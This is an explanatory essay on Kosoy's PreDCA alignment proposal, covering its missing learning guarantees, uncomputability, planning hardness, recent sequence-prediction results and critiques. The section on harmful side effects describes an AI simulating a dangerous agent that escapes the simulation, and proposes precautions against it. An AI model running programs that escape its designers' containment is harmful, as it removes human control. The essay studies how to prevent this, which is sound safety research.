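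The question came up again when a reader of Soto's explanation asked about the search for a good policy. Soto first answered that an imperfect search would produce a policy with random errors, which were unlikely to add up to a consistent wrong goal. The reader pointed out that the errors needn't be random, because a search keeps whatever does well under its own rules and can also favour patterns that survive the search but do the task badly. Soto agreed, and wondered whether PreDCA had merely moved the difficulty from a vast space of possible AIs to a vast space of possible shortcuts.

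The reader then objected that PreDCA seemed to solve the problem by assuming that someone would later develop an ideal learning theory with provable guarantees. Soto also found the solution underwhelming as stated, because its central piece was missing. As he understood it, the plan was to use the theory to find a learning method with a proof that optimisers can't manipulate its updates, and then to handle any remaining risks by simpler means. He thought Kosoy might have good unpublished reasons to expect success, but that others should be suspicious of the optimism until they had seen those reasons.

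The reader is right that the hard part remains. Kosoy is also right that a suitable theorem would deal with the problem, whatever shortcuts the algorithm used. But the theorem would have to show more than that the AI eventually finds the truth. A long-run guarantee, like the theorem about the universal prior, allows early mistakes, so in a world with traps the theorem would have to limit the damage those mistakes could do.

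### Programs with harmful side effects

An algorithm that converges on the right hypothesis still has to run on a physical computer. PreDCA's AI would learn partly by running other programs, and a few of those programs might affect the machine in ways its designers hadn't intended. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an AI that is certain running a program never has side effects. Such an AI might simulate a dangerous agent to see what it would do, and the agent might escape the simulation.

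Kosoy first hoped that the filter would prevent this. If the AI would run the dangerous program only because of a malign hypothesis, discarding that hypothesis would remove the reason to run it. But an AI could also run a dangerous program by accident while pursuing a good goal.

In her reply to Soto, Kosoy proposed giving the AI prior beliefs about side effects, such as that the vast majority of programs are harmless. If these beliefs are too pessimistic, the AI will run very few programs and learn very little, but if they are too optimistic, it will eventually run a harmful one. Kosoy hopes there is a workable range in between, and that the designers could widen it by making the computer more secure. She assumes that the AI's core program isn't powerful enough to cause such harm without running other programs.

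*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that the AI could slightly randomise the exact code it runs each time, so an attack that depended on one precise sequence of instructions would usually fail. All these precautions might make the AI slower or less capable. Kosoy doesn't yet know by how much, and says the loss might turn out to be small or provably unavoidable.

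## What separates the specification from a working system

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rigorous toy model of PreDCA or an experiment that tests it. Some of its components have exact definitions and theorems, while others exist only as descriptions in words:

| Component | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge transform | Defined, with its existence and basic properties proved | A theory of how an AI learns hypotheses of this kind |
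| Agency measure | Defined in several versions, with some simple properties shown | A version for agents with limited computing power, and a proof that the inferred goal is unique |
| Precursor test | Defined in 2022, with known holes | A way to handle decisions that a hypothesis already settles (the 2023 version has no separate test) |
| User identification | Described, with a sketch of the notion of causality it needs | Exact definitions of closeness and of a person's boundary |
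| Aggregation | A formula for the simplest version | A rule for putting different users' utility functions on one scale |
| Agreement conjecture | Conjectured informally | An exact statement, then a proof |
| Learning algorithm | Only described, as something to look for | A suitable prior, an algorithm and a guarantee |

The components depend on one another. For example, the AI can't count the agents in a room without a usable agency measure, and nobody can state the agreement conjecture exactly until IBP has an account of how beliefs change with evidence. A theorem about one component may need a new proof if another changes.

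### Why no computer can follow the specification directly

PreDCA uses description complexity (K) to weigh hypotheses and infer goals, but no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is above a million bits. That program would itself be a description of the string, perhaps a few thousand bits long, so the string's K couldn't be above a million.

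Limiting how long programs may run typically gives an agent that a computer could run in principle, but far too slowly to be useful, according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Researchers have also linked the difficulty of measuring description complexity under a time limit to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on these functions, so a fast general method for finding the shortest explanation of any data would probably break much of it.

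Planning is difficult even if the AI has only a few hypotheses. Suppose it has to choose between two doors that lock behind it. Under one hypothesis, the left door leads to a good room and the right door to a bad one. Under the other, the rooms are swapped. The AI can't find out which hypothesis is true without choosing, so no method of learning can guarantee a good result under both. In larger problems it can sometimes gather evidence first, but it has to work out in advance which experiments are safe and what each one would let it do next. Even approximating the best plan is NP-hard in worlds with traps, and this holds when there are only a few hypotheses and none of them involves chance. No known method stays fast as such problems grow, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

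The fast algorithms for environments with a small number of states don't solve the problem, because their priors exclude traps, usually don't give simpler hypotheses more weight, and can't describe anything like the real world. A room with 100 objects, each of which can be in 10 states, has 10<sup>100</sup> states, too many for an AI to learn about one at a time.

Kosoy therefore wants a language for hypotheses that is rich enough to describe the world but restricted enough to make planning efficient. One candidate has just two operations: combining parts of the world that don't interact, and nesting fast processes inside slower ones. The time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the length of the description. But most things in a real room interact, and Kosoy lists adding more operations as further work.

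Kosoy also hopes to get around traps by letting the AI experiment on programs instead of on the world, much as engineers can repeatedly test a bridge in simulation without risking a real collapse. In a note on what learning could mean in IBP, she divides the AI into three parts. A learner chooses programs for a simulator to run, studies the results, and then writes a program for a controller, which acts in the outside world. As the available computing time grows, the AI's losses should approach the lowest that any learner could achieve. So far this is a standard for judging learning algorithms, and it assumes that the AI can ignore the side effects of running programs.

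### The planned route to an implementation

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy prioritized these general problems and expected to work out most of PreDCA later. She called the 2023 version an informal model, meaning it used mathematical ideas without being fully rigorous. The next stage is a toy model, with exact definitions and theorems but completely unrealistic assumptions. The first toy model might require only that a computer could run the AI in principle, or not even that. A later one might require the AI's running time to be polynomial in the number of states in its hypotheses. A still later one might require it to be polynomial in the length of the hypotheses' descriptions, which is much stricter because a few hundred bits can describe a world with more states than there are atoms in the universe.

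The next step would be a semi-realistic model, which people could conceivably implement in a utopian scenario, such as one where all other work on AI capabilities stopped for 100 years. The designers would also need answers from fields outside computer science, such as cognitive science. The final system might run code with formally verified guarantees, or it might use an algorithm only loosely based on the model, along with a convincing argument that the differences don't matter. Kosoy expects to begin describing a feasible algorithm only after substantial progress on the general theory.

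PreDCA is still at the informal stage, and most of the published progress since 2023 concerns the general theory.

### Results since 2023

Two of the new results, the conservative bridge transform and an interpretation of quantum mechanics by Gergely Szűcs, support the account of which computations the universe runs. Most of the others concern the learning algorithm.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses leave part of the world open. For example, a household robot can learn fixed probabilities for how objects move, but it has only a set of possible distributions for how people behave, and people may react to what it did earlier. The robot's regret is the reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start, minus the reward it expects to get while learning. Suppose that, under the true hypothesis,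 one action has an expected reward of at least 0.3 per round and another of at least 0.5. The robot could then have guaranteed an expected total of 50 over 100 rounds. If it averages a total of 42 while learning, its regret is 8. It may earn more than 50 if people behave better than the worst case.

Appel and Kosoy proved upper and lower bounds on regret that together determine which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. In one standard setting, they showed that total regret need grow only with the square root of the number of episodes *T*, whereas the earlier bound grew with *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Halving the average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes under the new bound and eight times as many under the old one. This supports Kosoy's view that an agent can learn even if none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. But the algorithm isn't computationally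 efficient, and the result assumes that each episode starts afresh, so no mistake does permanent damage.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) allows a learner to predict several outcomes at once. A forecast of "rain or snow" is correct if it snows, provided that the true hypothesis also allowed rain. For any class of hypotheses, the best possible limit on mistakes over *N* rounds either stays constant or grows as √*N* or *N*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kosoy wanted to build complex models out of partial ones that allow several outcomes, but she later said that her attempts to get efficient algorithms this way hadn't produced much.

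*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) takes a different approach, which has gone further. It presents a fast method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence, with a proved limit on its mistakes. The method works well on deterministic sequences with a lot of repetition. It divides the past symbols into pieces, each the longest possible copy of something earlier, or a single symbol if that symbol has never appeared before. To make a prediction, it finds every earlier occurrence of the current piece and counts the symbol that followed each one as a vote.

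If the winning symbol is wrong, at least half of the votes were wrong, and the method drops the places that cast them. A sequence of *n* symbols has fewer than *n* places to begin with, so this can happen at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* times before the piece ends. The method may also get the first symbol of each piece wrong. For a sequence with *m* pieces, this gives

mistakes ≤ *m*(1 + log<sub>2</sub> *n*)

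A sequence of 2<sup>20</sup> symbols, or about a million, that divides into 50 pieces would therefore cause at most 1,050 mistakes. Like K, the number of pieces measures how simple the sequence is, but a computer can calculate it quickly.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) extends the approach to patterns made by interleaving simpler sequences, as 010101 interleaves 000 and 111. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) gives a predictor that needs much less memory but handles a narrower range of these patterns. Whether this trade-off is unavoidable is an open problem. Kosoy did the core mathematics with little help from AI, but AI systems, mainly Claude Fable 5, used her notes to write most of the paper outside the introduction, filled in technical details, and found some minor errors.

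Sequence prediction is a long way from PreDCA, because the predictor takes no actions and has no user. When Kosoy announced the first of these papers in April 2026, she planned to move on to richer languages, then to agents that act under Knightian uncertainty, then to agents that reason about their own computations, and finally to IBP. She thought this would arguably solve the problem of unwanted optimisers arising inside an AI and allow progress towards a full solution of technical alignment. She saw no barrier in principle to extending the results much further, though each step is a substantial research problem. None of this work addresses how to recognise the user or how to put different users' utility functions on one scale.

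### Whether the theory could help in time

In February 2023, a mathematician who had spent about three months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy's mentorship published a mostly critical review of it. The reviewer accepted that we can sometimes learn about real systems from an ideal model. For example, a simple opening trap that fails against a perfect chess player will probably fail against Garry Kasparov too. But the reviewer expected the first AI systems capable of defeating humanity to be less like a perfect chess player than like Napoleon, who had goals and sometimes changed his mind in the face of evidence. The reviewer argued that a better mathematical theory of ideal agents wouldn't have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements or helped his schoolteacher raise him to be a peaceful citizen.

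The reviewer also found surprisingly few results behind the imposing mathematics, though the output was impressive for two people working on hard problems for a few years. In 2026, Kosoy described the gap between theory and practical algorithms as the most serious criticism of her research programme. She wrote that all the programme's models before the work on sequence prediction had been either very simple or impossible to run.

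*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues for pursuing the theory anyway. Its reasons include that we can't tell from experiments alone how far their results will carry over to more capable systems, and that people who understand heat, work and entropy think more clearly about engines, even when they don't calculate anything. The comparison with engines is a good answer to the objection that a theory is useless unless it makes exact predictions, but it only partly answers the point about Napoleon. Thermodynamics applies to badly built engines as well as good ones, and a theory of agents would need to apply to badly built agents too. Kosoy's agency measure attempts this by giving imperfect agents a score, but nobody has tested it on a real one.

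Kosoy also compares the goal with cryptography. A proof that an AI design is aligned within a mathematical model would replace a chain of doubtful arguments with assumptions that people could check. It wouldn't make the system safe by itself, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. The comparison is fair, but PreDCA's assumptions would be harder to check than cryptography's. Cryptographers can publish a problem and let everyone try to solve it, while it is much less clear how to test whether people are close enough to being physicalist agents. The designers might discover a mistake only after the AI had acted on it.

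Any guarantee would also have to apply to the AI that people build. Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning already uses something like the simplicity prior she is looking for. If so, her new complexity measures might explain how neural networks generalise, which researchers could test. She acknowledges that deep learning currently has few strong guarantees. One reader asked how well her method predicts ordinary text, and guessed "not great". Even a theorem about how accurately a network predicts wouldn't show whose goals an AI built from it would pursue. Kosoy gives the theory of deep learning a lower priority, partly because many other people work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable. Her most ambitious hope is that the new algorithms will lead to AI that doesn't use deep learning at all. The critical reviewer expected opaque training methods to produce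 advanced AI first.

Later reviews of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disagree about its importance. One reviewer called it underrated, arguing that people who plan to automate alignment research rarely say what the automated researchers should work on, and that Kosoy's problems are a good candidate. Another called such work overrated compared with approaches that rely on automating research. The two views are partly compatible, since AI systems that are good at mathematics could work on Kosoy's open problems. That would help only if they solved the problems before somebody built a dangerous AI by other means. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her programme would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether one would come in time.

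The discussion of *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* includes the objection that nobody can specify even one human with mathematical precision, so designers have to rely on machine learning to do it. PreDCA doesn't need a formula for Ada because it uses general definitions of an agent and of closeness to the AI, but neither definition is ready.

The same post expressed the hope that Kosoy and Appel wouldn't decide by themselves that they had specified alignment correctly and build a superintelligent AI on that basis. Kosoy replied that she does hope to build one based on Computational Superimitation or a successor, but only once the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have been extensively checked, including through experiments on scaled-down models with interpretability tools derived from the theory. She would also proceed only if waiting for stronger evidence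 were no longer feasible because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and wouldn't agree to pause. Her group would support a global moratorium that applied to its own work. Without one, it doesn't promise to wait for an academic consensus, which Kosoy expects never to come.
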